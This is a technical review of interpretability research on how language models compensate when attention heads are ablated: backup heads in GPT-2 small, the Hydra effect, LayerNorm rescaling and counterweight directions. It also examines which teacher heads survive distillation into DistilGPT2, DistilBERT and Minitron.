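This measure is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change leaves the model's probabilities the same. It can also be computed without knowing the right answer. But it ignores direction, so a head whose removal would help the model can score as high as a backup.

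Gong and colleagues' proof that scores from the intact model can miss a backup rests on a simple example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are gone. Let $a_b$ be the activation of a backup, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation, and let $w$ be the change in the logits that favours the right answer. The model's output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

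While the primaries are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the derivative with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)\,w = 0$. A useless head that has the same activation but doesn't appear in the formula would give the same measurements. Once the primaries are removed, the bracket equals $a_b$, so the output depends on the backup but still not on the useless head.

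The proof covers only scores built from these measurements. The backup in the proof also contributes nothing while the model is intact, whereas L10H6 contributes a little.

The score is also connected to interactions between heads, because the change from $\delta z_u$ to $\delta z_{u|S}$ equals the sum of every interaction between $u$ and the primaries. With three primaries there are seven such interactions: three with one primary, three with two and one with all three. The method obtains their sum without measuring each one separately. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 ablated runs over the test sentences, two for each candidate and one with only the primaries removed.

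### Does the score find the known backups?

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads by this score and checked where the eight known backups fell. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1.

| Heads ranked by | Name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | present | 0.603 |
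| Best gradient-based estimate of the head's effect | present | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |
| Change in the head's direct contribution to the right name | both | 0.971 |
| How closely the head's activity tracks the name movers' | present | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last token to the right name | present | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the gradient-based estimate, its ROC-AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

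However, 0.665 is the best result only among methods that estimate how much each head matters to the intact model's output. The methods in the last two rows also use the intact model, and they do about as well as conditional co-ablation. They don't contradict the proof, because they use information that it excludes. One compares each head with the name movers, and the other relies on knowing that name movers attend to the right name. Backups in GPT-2 small can therefore be detected in the intact model with this kind of information about the name movers.

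The ROC-AUC of 0.941 can also mislead. Only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, so a ranking can score well and still place many other heads near the top. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads are known backups, and the top 20 contain about six. The other four in the top eight may be mistakes, or they may help to compensate but fall below Wang and colleagues' 2% threshold.

The test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favors any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second list, made up of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time, so its advantage doesn't depend on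 how Wang and colleagues chose the backups.

### Do the backups belong to these particular name movers?

The eight known backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, and removing three other important heads does not produce the same ranking. To test this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that were most like the name movers in how much damage their removal did, how far it shifted the output and how deep in the model they were. With these sets as the primaries, the ROC-AUC for the known backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

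The analyst has to supply the primary heads, but the list can be incomplete. Gong and colleagues started with the most important name mover and added the others in order of importance, and the ROC-AUC was about 0.94 or higher with one, two or all three. Wrong entries do more harm than missing ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. For a task that nobody has studied, the analyst would have to find the primary heads separately.

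A high score shows that a head matters more once the primary heads are gone, but not that its response keeps the model working. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze a chosen set of heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Any further fall in the logit difference measures how much their response had compensated for the removal.

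| Heads frozen | Further fall in logit difference | Known backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 known backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top 8 by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top 8 by effect with the name movers removed | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top 8 by gradient-based estimate | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top 8 by similarity of activity to the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| 8 random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The response of the known backups clearly matters, since preventing it lowers the logit difference twice as much as removing the name movers did. But the test is poor at distinguishing backups from other heads. Freezing the gradient-based set, which contains no known backups, lowers the logit difference even more than freezing the backups. One possible reason is that a frozen negative name mover would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength, which also lowers the logit difference. Results for the random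 sets also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing their top eight heads had the same effect as removing the known backups, with the name movers removed in both cases. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only modestly closer than the 1.24 for random heads. The full output distributions matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads. The method finds heads that matter after the name movers are removed, but its top eight are not interchangeable with the known backups.

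### Other tasks and models

Gong and colleagues had a list of known backup heads only for the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, so they had to use indirect tests elsewhere. In one such test, also in GPT-2 small, they removed four groups of primary heads (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), each under three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation between each head's score and the damage from freezing it was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but it averaged only 0.12.

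They also tried eight models outside the GPT-2 family, on a task that every language model of this kind can do to some extent. The model reads a random sequence of tokens twice and has to predict the second copy, which is the usual job of induction heads. Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each model as the primaries and let each method choose ten more heads to remove with them. The numbers show the total damage as a multiple of the damage from removing the primaries and ten random heads:

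| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Gradient-based estimate | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
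| Average over model families | 6.70 | 6.86 | 3.75 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random choice on all eight models, and it beat taking the next ten induction heads on five of them. But the gradient-based estimate, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average. Removing heads that already matter in the intact model would also do a lot of damage in this test, whether or not they are backups. The results therefore show that conditional co-ablation picks important heads in other models, but they don't show that those models have backups like the ones in GPT-2 small.

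The roles of individual heads may not carry over either, even to a similar model. GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, also has a head that lowers the logit of a name in IOI sentences. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), that name is the repeated one, "John", rather than "Mary". This helps with the task, so removing the head would hurt performance, whereas removing either negative name mover's direct contribution in GPT-2 small raises the logit difference.

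## How common is compensation, and what produces it?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for the loss of three particular heads on one artificial task. Experiments with factual prompts and ordinary text later found compensation in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to that circuit. The cause is less settled. Some of the effect comes from a normalisation step unrelated to backup heads, and in October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues argued that apparent compensation is opposition that already existed in the intact model.

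### Removing a whole attention layer

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample-ablated one layer at a time. Ablating an attention layer removes all its heads at once. They tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit.

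They expected the total effect of each ablation to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because losing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller, so later layers must have been making up part of the loss. To locate the compensation, they measured the direct effect (DE) of every later layer before and after the ablation, and added up the changes:

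$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(\text{DE}_l^{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

"The Hydra Effect" reports that when attention layer 18 was removed on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper names this effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was removed.

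At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation also closely followed the size of the loss, and at layer 23 a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variation between prompts. Attention provided more of the compensation for earlier layers, while compensation for layer 23 came almost entirely from the MLPs. The early layers didn't fit this pattern, because they have almost no direct effect and matter mainly through how later layers use their output.

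### Removing single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text instead. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and adds nothing after ablation. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which means that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and don't count it as repair.

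Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model, and one million tokens from its training text. They resample-ablated each head in turn and averaged the results. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They then repeated the measurement on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in all these models. A typical head writes strongly towards the correct token in only a few places, so for each head they kept the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The figures therefore describe heads at their most useful, and self-repair may differ on an average token.

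The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for heads in Pythia-410M and found that the same head could go almost unrepaired on one token and be more than fully repaired on another, so that removing it improved the prediction. For one head, L20H14, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit after the head was removed, which suggests that repair was nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair follows no simple rule and probably has several causes.

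### Is dropout the cause?

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, which discourages a network from depending on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the idea.

Compensation can arise without dropout, but dropout may still influence it in models that use it. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, the mechanism behind the negative name movers, in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker there than in GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, however, the Pythia models use separate matrices to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they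 were trained with dropout.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary training may produce a natural form of dropout. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates such failures would learn better, even if nobody ablates it afterwards.

### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Before computing the logits, GPT-2 and Pythia models apply LayerNorm, which divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Llama models use RMSNorm, which has the same effect here. Removing a head often shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the outputs of other components. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

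Rushing and Nanda work out the result for a head with no later heads or MLPs to react to its removal:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the boost is 0.2 and the loss is 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale produces a self-repair of 0.19.

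The size of the boost depends on the ablation method. With resample ablation of head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head contributes most. This rose to 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They calculated the share for each token and limited it to the range 0% to 100%, because the unrestricted values were too extreme to average. They regard the figure as only a rough indication. In places they describe it as 30% of all self-repair, which is a different quantity unless repair is complete.

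Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor (leaving aside a fixed bias), so it can make the model more or less confident but, unlike a backup head, can't change which token ranks first. It also needs no learned backup, so a student model with the same kind of normalisation would show some repair from rescaling however its developers trained it.

### Neurons and heads that cancel others

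Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component reads the head's output and subtracts $0.7x$, so together they add $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the formula above gives a self-repair of $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

They traced the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. After ablating L10H11 in Pythia-160M, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair of each token. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, although the MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the one with the largest response compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 on more than 40% of the tokens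 selected.

These neurons differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Anti-erasure explains only part of the MLP response, since roughly 40% of neurons in the layer also changed slightly, in both directions. Rushing and Nanda don't give an overall share for anti-erasure, because the figure would shift with small changes to the experiment.

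Copy suppression is the equivalent in attention heads. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair by later attention heads in the IOI task to the two negative name movers. This figure can't be added to the 30% for LayerNorm, which is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text.

Most of the known backup heads seem to respond to some signal in the name movers' output other than the part that directly favours the right name. McDougall and colleagues split the change in that output into this part and the remainder, then edited each separately into the queries of later heads. For most backup heads, leaving out the part that favours the name made little difference. Nobody had identified the other signal at the time.

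Heads that suppress the right answer can be useful in an intact model. L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether this is why the head formed. It may instead have formed because it corrects earlier heads that copy words too readily. Either benefit would explain why training produced the head, even if helping the model survive ablations played no part.

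### A theory of spare heads

Backup heads need a different explanation, since they add to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda discuss one they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the prediction in the residual stream. An early component marks a task, such as copying a name, as needed. The first head able to do the task does it and marks it as done, so later heads with the same ability stay inactive. If the first head is missing, the task is still marked as needed and a later head does it.

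Some evidence fits this explanation. The backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, and they began copying names in the IOI task as well when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the head reads and ran the model again, the head contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount they added.

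But the hypothesis doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. It is also hard to describe the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit as improving a draft, because they prepare information for later heads. The definition of self-repair used here would largely miss compensation for such heads anyway, since it starts from a head's direct effect.

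### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares only two states of the model, so it is hard to tell from one whether compensation comes from spare heads or from cancelled opposition. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the signal gradually.

They work with pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single fact. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the prompt in question and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the neuron to

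$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

A dose of $\lambda = +1$ leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the partner. Solving for $\lambda$ shows which dose any ablation delivers. If an ablation sets the neuron to $v$, then

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, mean ablation with an average of 3 is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, but +1.5 on the false statement, which exaggerates the normal signal. For the neurons they studied, Ahmad and colleagues found that even mean ablation could produce a dose as extreme as 5.1 on a single pair, because dividing by a small contrast gives a large dose.

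This might explain some of the noise in earlier studies. When resample ablation draws replacements from the same task, a replacement can leave the signal nearly intact if its prompt has the same answer, or reverse it if its prompt has the opposite answer. This wouldn't explain all of the noise, because Rushing and Nanda drew their replacements from unrelated text and also compared very different tokens.

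### Testing for a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) label statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The team varied the strength of its intervention on these neurons and measured how later "directions" in the model responded. A direction is a finer unit than a head. It is a neuron or a piece of a head's or MLP's output that always writes along the same vector.

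They measured a direction's contribution at a given dose by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, with the core dosed there too, and recording how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. Unlike a direct effect, this includes the direction's effects through later components. They claim that for doses from +1 to −1, the contribution follows the straight line given earlier, $E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$, where $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. They again call a direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, and one with a positive slope a relay. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, both $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are about −0.4, so the line gives a contribution of about −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 with the core's signal removed and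 0 with the signal reversed.

Of the 81 later directions, 68 passed their test, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The directions were chosen for their connection to words such as "true" and "wrong", so this ratio doesn't represent the model as a whole. A direction passes if its slope differs reliably from zero, which can happen even when the response is curved.

To test whether the response is a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked their predictions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curves through the same three points predicted the new measurements better. As Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, the results show that the response is smooth and nearly straight, but they don't favor a straight line over other smooth curves.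 Past −1 the response flattens and the line no longer fits.

Renormalisation explains little of this response. In a check of three prominent counterweights from three of the models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half the cases it would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Each of these counterweights also switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it at a strong enough dose, which rescaling by a positive number can't cause. This doesn't conflict with the 30% estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with another, which needn't shrink the residual stream, whereas deletion usually does. They say their check doesn't carry over to deletion.

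The counterweights were present in both the instruction-tuned models tested and their base models. In Mistral-7B, however, the counterweights restored 24% to 25% of the lost margin in the base model and only 8% to 11% in the tuned one. Further training can evidently change how much a model compensates, at least relative to the strength of its answers.

### The same test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 small, with pairs of IOI sentences in which the two names trade places. They varied the dose on two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured ten heads in later layers. The seven counterweights among them differ widely in strength:

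| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Slope | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| L10H2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| L11H6 | not one of the eight known backups | −0.058 | yes |
| L10H0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| L11H10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| L11H9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| L10H10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
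| L10H6 | backup | −0.012 | no clear slope |
| L10H1 | backup | −0.004 | no clear slope |

(Ahmad and colleagues label L11H6 a backup, but it isn't on Wang and colleagues' list.)

L10H7 has a slope seven times the next largest, which fits its role as a copy suppressor. The response of L11H10 is curved, plausibly because that head receives much of the name movers' signal through L10H7. Setting L10H7 to the same dose as the name movers made the response of L11H10 nearly straight and almost quadrupled its slope.

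The two backups without a clear slope are harder to fit into a general account. Gong and colleagues found that L10H6 contributes three times as much when the name movers are gone, but it barely reacted here. This may be because swapping the names changes which name the name movers copy but doesn't stop them from copying one, so a backup that reacts to the absence of any copied name would have little to react to. There are other possible reasons, including that the third name mover was left alone. The result also depends on the rule for picking the replacement activations, since all ten heads had reliable slopes under a different rule.

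### Recruited reserve or released opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation after ablation comes from existing opposition weakening, rather than from a reserve switching on. Their main evidence is how the response changes as the primary's signal falls. A reserve that switches on when the primary fails should do nothing until the signal drops below some threshold and then jump, while existing opposition should weaken in proportion to the signal.

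A made-up example shows what this test can and can't decide. A primary head adds 4 to the logit difference, and one later component responds to it. The middle columns show the later component's contribution as the primary's signal goes from full strength to nothing:

| Later component | Full signal | Half signal | No signal | Logit difference before and after removing the primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
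| Opponent that cancels 70% of the primary | −2.8 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.2 → 0 |
| Reserve that takes over gradually | 0 | +1.4 | +2.8 | 4 → 2.8 |
| Reserve that switches on below a threshold | 0 | 0 | +2.8 | 4 → 2.8 |

In all three rows, removing the primary head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and self-repair is 2.8, so an ordinary ablation can't distinguish them by that measure. Ablating the primary head by half identifies the switch but can't separate the opponent from the gradual reserve, because both follow a straight line with the same negative slope. Those two differ in the intact model, where the opponent's contribution is negative and the reserve's is zero.

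The dose law is therefore evidence against switches but not against reserves in general. The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof contributes nothing in the intact model, but its contribution rises linearly if the primaries in their formula weaken gradually. Ahmad and colleagues would call this backup a counterweight. Their results include a similar case in Mistral-7B, where the fitted line for one neuron in layer 24 starts at almost exactly 0 in the intact model and rises to about +0.1 when the core's signal is gone. Calling that neuron a standing opponent seems a stretch, even though its slope is fixed.

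The difference affects how robust a model is. In the example, the relative drop is 100% with the opponent, because the primary was supplying everything that remained after the cancellation, and 30% with either reserve. A high self-repair score therefore doesn't show that a model can do without a head.

The IOI circuit shows evidence of both. The negative name movers, which oppose the right answer, contribute a large part of the compensation. But the eight backups, as a group, already supported the right answer in the intact model, so the loss of a negative contribution can't explain why their support rose after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Their support also rose gradually when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps, which suggests that these heads don't switch on all at once.

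The evidence against switches is inconclusive because both teams averaged over many prompts, and Gong and colleagues also averaged over the eight backups. If a component switches on at a different threshold for each prompt, the average can still rise almost linearly. Plotting the response separately for each prompt, at more doses, would show whether there are jumps. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out components that have almost no connection to the primary in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They say finding one would disprove their general conjecture for that setting.

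Standing opposition seems to be widespread. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Patrawala and colleagues, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, in which layers reduce the effects of the layers just before them. They also cite Mark Oskin's 2026 paper *Through the Looking Glass*, which reports that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token are typically seven times as large as those carrying it. Oskin's figure describes intact models, so it doesn't measure how much of that opposition would disappear if a particular head were removed.

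## Which of the teacher's heads survive in the student?

Developers may copy a student's attention head from the teacher before training, or the head may form during training. The three students that Haskins and Adams studied all began as their teachers with half the layers removed, so many of their heads are probably altered copies. Which heads survive therefore depends on which layers the developers kept and on how distillation changed those layers' heads.

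### How the developers made the three students

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) cut BERT from 12 layers to 6. They kept 12 heads per layer and the same vector length, so they could start the student with the teacher's weights by "taking one layer out of two". They then trained it on BERT's original data with the sum of three losses, which were the distillation loss described earlier, a loss for predicting hidden words, and a loss that pulls the student's internal vectors towards the direction of the teacher's. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tests (77.0 compared with 79.5).

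Starting the student from random weights instead of copied ones lowered its GLUE score by 3.69 points, more than removing any single loss did. Removing the distillation loss lowered the score by 2.96 points.

DistilGPT2 is the equivalent student for GPT-2 small, with 72 heads instead of 144. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), it was also initialized with every other layer of its teacher. Hugging Face, which made both students, trained it on an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, using the distillation loss and the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

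The third student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, is much larger. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, made it by deleting 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. When they deleted the 16 layers that mattered least individually, accuracy on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 59.5% when they deleted layers 16 to 31 as a block, so they used that method. They probably number the layers from 1 and keep the final layer, since they also found the last layers to be among the most important. They then trained the student on 94 billion tokens to match the teacher's output probabilities, with no other loss.

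Haskins and Adams compare Minitron with the released Llama 3.1 8B, but Minitron's teacher was a fine-tuned version of that model. Minitron's developers didn't have Llama's original training data, so they first fine-tuned the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of their own. Some of the differences between Minitron and the released Llama may come from this fine-tuning.

Distillation didn't restore everything that the deleted layers had done. Minitron scored 58.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Minitron scored 16.8% and Llama 48.6%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score to 23.9%, about half of Llama's. However, a version that Sreenivas and colleagues trained on maths, code and instructions reached 71.1%, compared with 83.8% for the instruction-tuned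 Llama. So a low score just after distillation doesn't mean that the remaining layers can't do the task.

Haskins and Adams didn't match individual heads between Llama and Minitron, because finding full circuits in such large models would have been too complex. The evidence on individual heads comes from the two smaller students.

### Which layers did DistilGPT2 inherit?

Sanh and colleagues don't list the layers they copied, but the numbering of the heads is a clue. Copying a layer keeps its 12 heads in order, so head 4 of the teacher's layer becomes head 4 of the student's. A head that formed during the student's training could have any number, because the order of heads within a layer doesn't affect what the layer computes.

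Haskins and Adams matched heads by comparing their attention patterns, and four of their GPT-2 matches keep the head number: L4H4 to L2H4, L7H11 to L3H11, L9H1 to L4H1 and L4H11 to L2H11. If these are copies, student layers 2, 3 and 4 came from teacher layers 4, 7 and 9. Spacing six layers evenly from layer 0 to layer 11 gives 0, 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8 and 11, which round to 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 and fit all four matches. Taking every other layer would not fit, because it would select only even or only odd layers. The script that Hugging Face used to extract the student's starting weights would show directly which layers were copied.

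Matches from other tasks provide a further test. Two come from *How Does Model Distillation Impact Circuits?*, a blog post by rishabhranawat that compares the two models on choosing the right pronoun.

| Teacher head | Role | Reported match in DistilGPT2 | Match expected from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | detects numerals | L2H4 | L2H4 |
| L7H11 | moves numerals to the last token | L3H11 | L3H11 |
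| L9H1 | produces the next number | L4H1 | L4H1 |
| L4H11 | attends to the previous token | L2H11 | L2H11 |
| L11H8 | helps choose a pronoun | L5H8 | L5H8 |
| L0H1 | detects duplicate tokens | L0H5 | L0H1 |
| L9H9 | name mover | L5H2 | L4H9 |
| L5H5 | induction | L3H10 | none (layer 5 skipped) |
| L10H9 | helps choose a pronoun | L5H1 | none (layer 10 skipped) |

The list is based on the first four rows, so only L11H8 is independent evidence for it. Still, if heads were matched at random, each match would keep its head number one time in 12, and the chance that five or more of the nine would keep theirs is about 1 in 2,600.

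The induction match may also reflect copying. On the inferred list, student L3H10 comes from teacher L7H10, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka classify as an induction head. Haskins and Adams may therefore have found an inherited induction head but compared it with the wrong teacher head.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka provide broader evidence, although they don't present it as a test of copying. They measured the similarity between the attention patterns of paired teacher and student heads. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.894 when they paired each student layer with the teacher layer at the same relative depth, and 0.631 when they paired layers with the same number. They describe the relative-depth pairing as using teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, but one of their results tables lists 6 and 8 instead of 7 and 9.

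The BERT matches aren't where the copied heads should be. Haskins and Adams match BERT's L4H2 to DistilBERT's L1H9, and L4H0 to L0H0. If Hugging Face used the same list of layers for both students, the copies should be at L2H2 and L2H0. The second match has the expected head number, but it is in layer 0 instead of layer 2.

Sanh and colleagues state that they copied layers into DistilBERT, so the problem probably lies in how heads were matched between the two models. BERT and DistilBERT both do poorly on the numeral task used to find these heads. On 384 examples, BERT's average logit difference was about 0.7 and DistilBERT's was −0.17, and Haskins and Adams describe the heads' roles as noisy. Two heads can have similar attention patterns without a common origin, so comparing their ablation effects may mean comparing unrelated heads. Haskins and Adams don't report what L2H2 and L2H0 do.

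### What training changed in the inherited heads

Even a copied head has to adapt, because L9H1 reads the residual stream after nine layers have written to it, while its copy, L4H1, reads it after only four.

Haskins and Adams looked at the five tokens each of these heads promotes most strongly in number sequences. The correct next number was among them in 87% of examples for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. The last number given, which is the wrong answer, was among them in 59% of examples for the teacher's head and 4% for the student's. Either distillation made this head more specialised, or the head no longer receives the signal that led it to promote the last number.

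Distillation may also have removed a duplicate head. In the teacher's layer 4, restoring the clean attention of either L4H4 or L4H10 to a corrupted run recovered performance, and Haskins and Adams suggest that L4H10 is a backup. In the student, mainly L2H4 recovered performance. Copying the teacher's layer 4 would have put a version of L4H10 at L2H10, so the missing layers can't directly explain why that head no longer helps. This is only one head on one task, but showing that training reduces redundancy, rather than the removal of layers, would require this kind of evidence.

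An earlier study of DistilGPT2, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023), found some of the same heads without using the teacher. It tested the model on plain runs of numbers, such as "147 148 149 150". The whole model was almost always right. With the MLPs intact and all but six heads resample-ablated using another run of numbers, accuracy was still 86%.

The six heads are L2H6, L2H7, L2H11, L3H10, L4H1 and L4H9. On the inferred list, L2H11 descends from a previous token head, L3H10 from the induction head L7H10, and L4H9 from the name mover L9H9.

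The numeral detector L2H4 isn't one of the six. Teplica found that replacing its output mattered a lot when the replacement came from random numbers, but hardly at all when it came from another run of consecutive numbers. This is probably because L2H4 helps the model detect that the numbers are consecutive, and an output from another consecutive run still carries that information. Its attention pattern fits this role, since the head attends to the number just below the current one.

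### Why does the greater-than task survive?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 on two tasks whose circuits were already known. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number, which here should be above 32. The score is the total probability of all valid endings. GPT-2 small scored 0.855 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.750, which is 87.7% of the teacher's score.

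That percentage slightly overstates the student's performance, because a model can score well above zero without comparing the years. If the starting years were spread evenly over the century, a model that gave every ending from 00 to 99 the same probability would score about 0.5. The student would keep about 70% of the teacher's advantage over that baseline.

The teacher's main head for this task is again L9H1, and its counterpart in the student is again L4H1. Their attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping, in which the student moves a late mechanism into its shallower stack. A simpler explanation is that the student's layer 4 was copied from the teacher's layer 9. If so, the comparison head was in place before training began, and distillation only had to keep it working.

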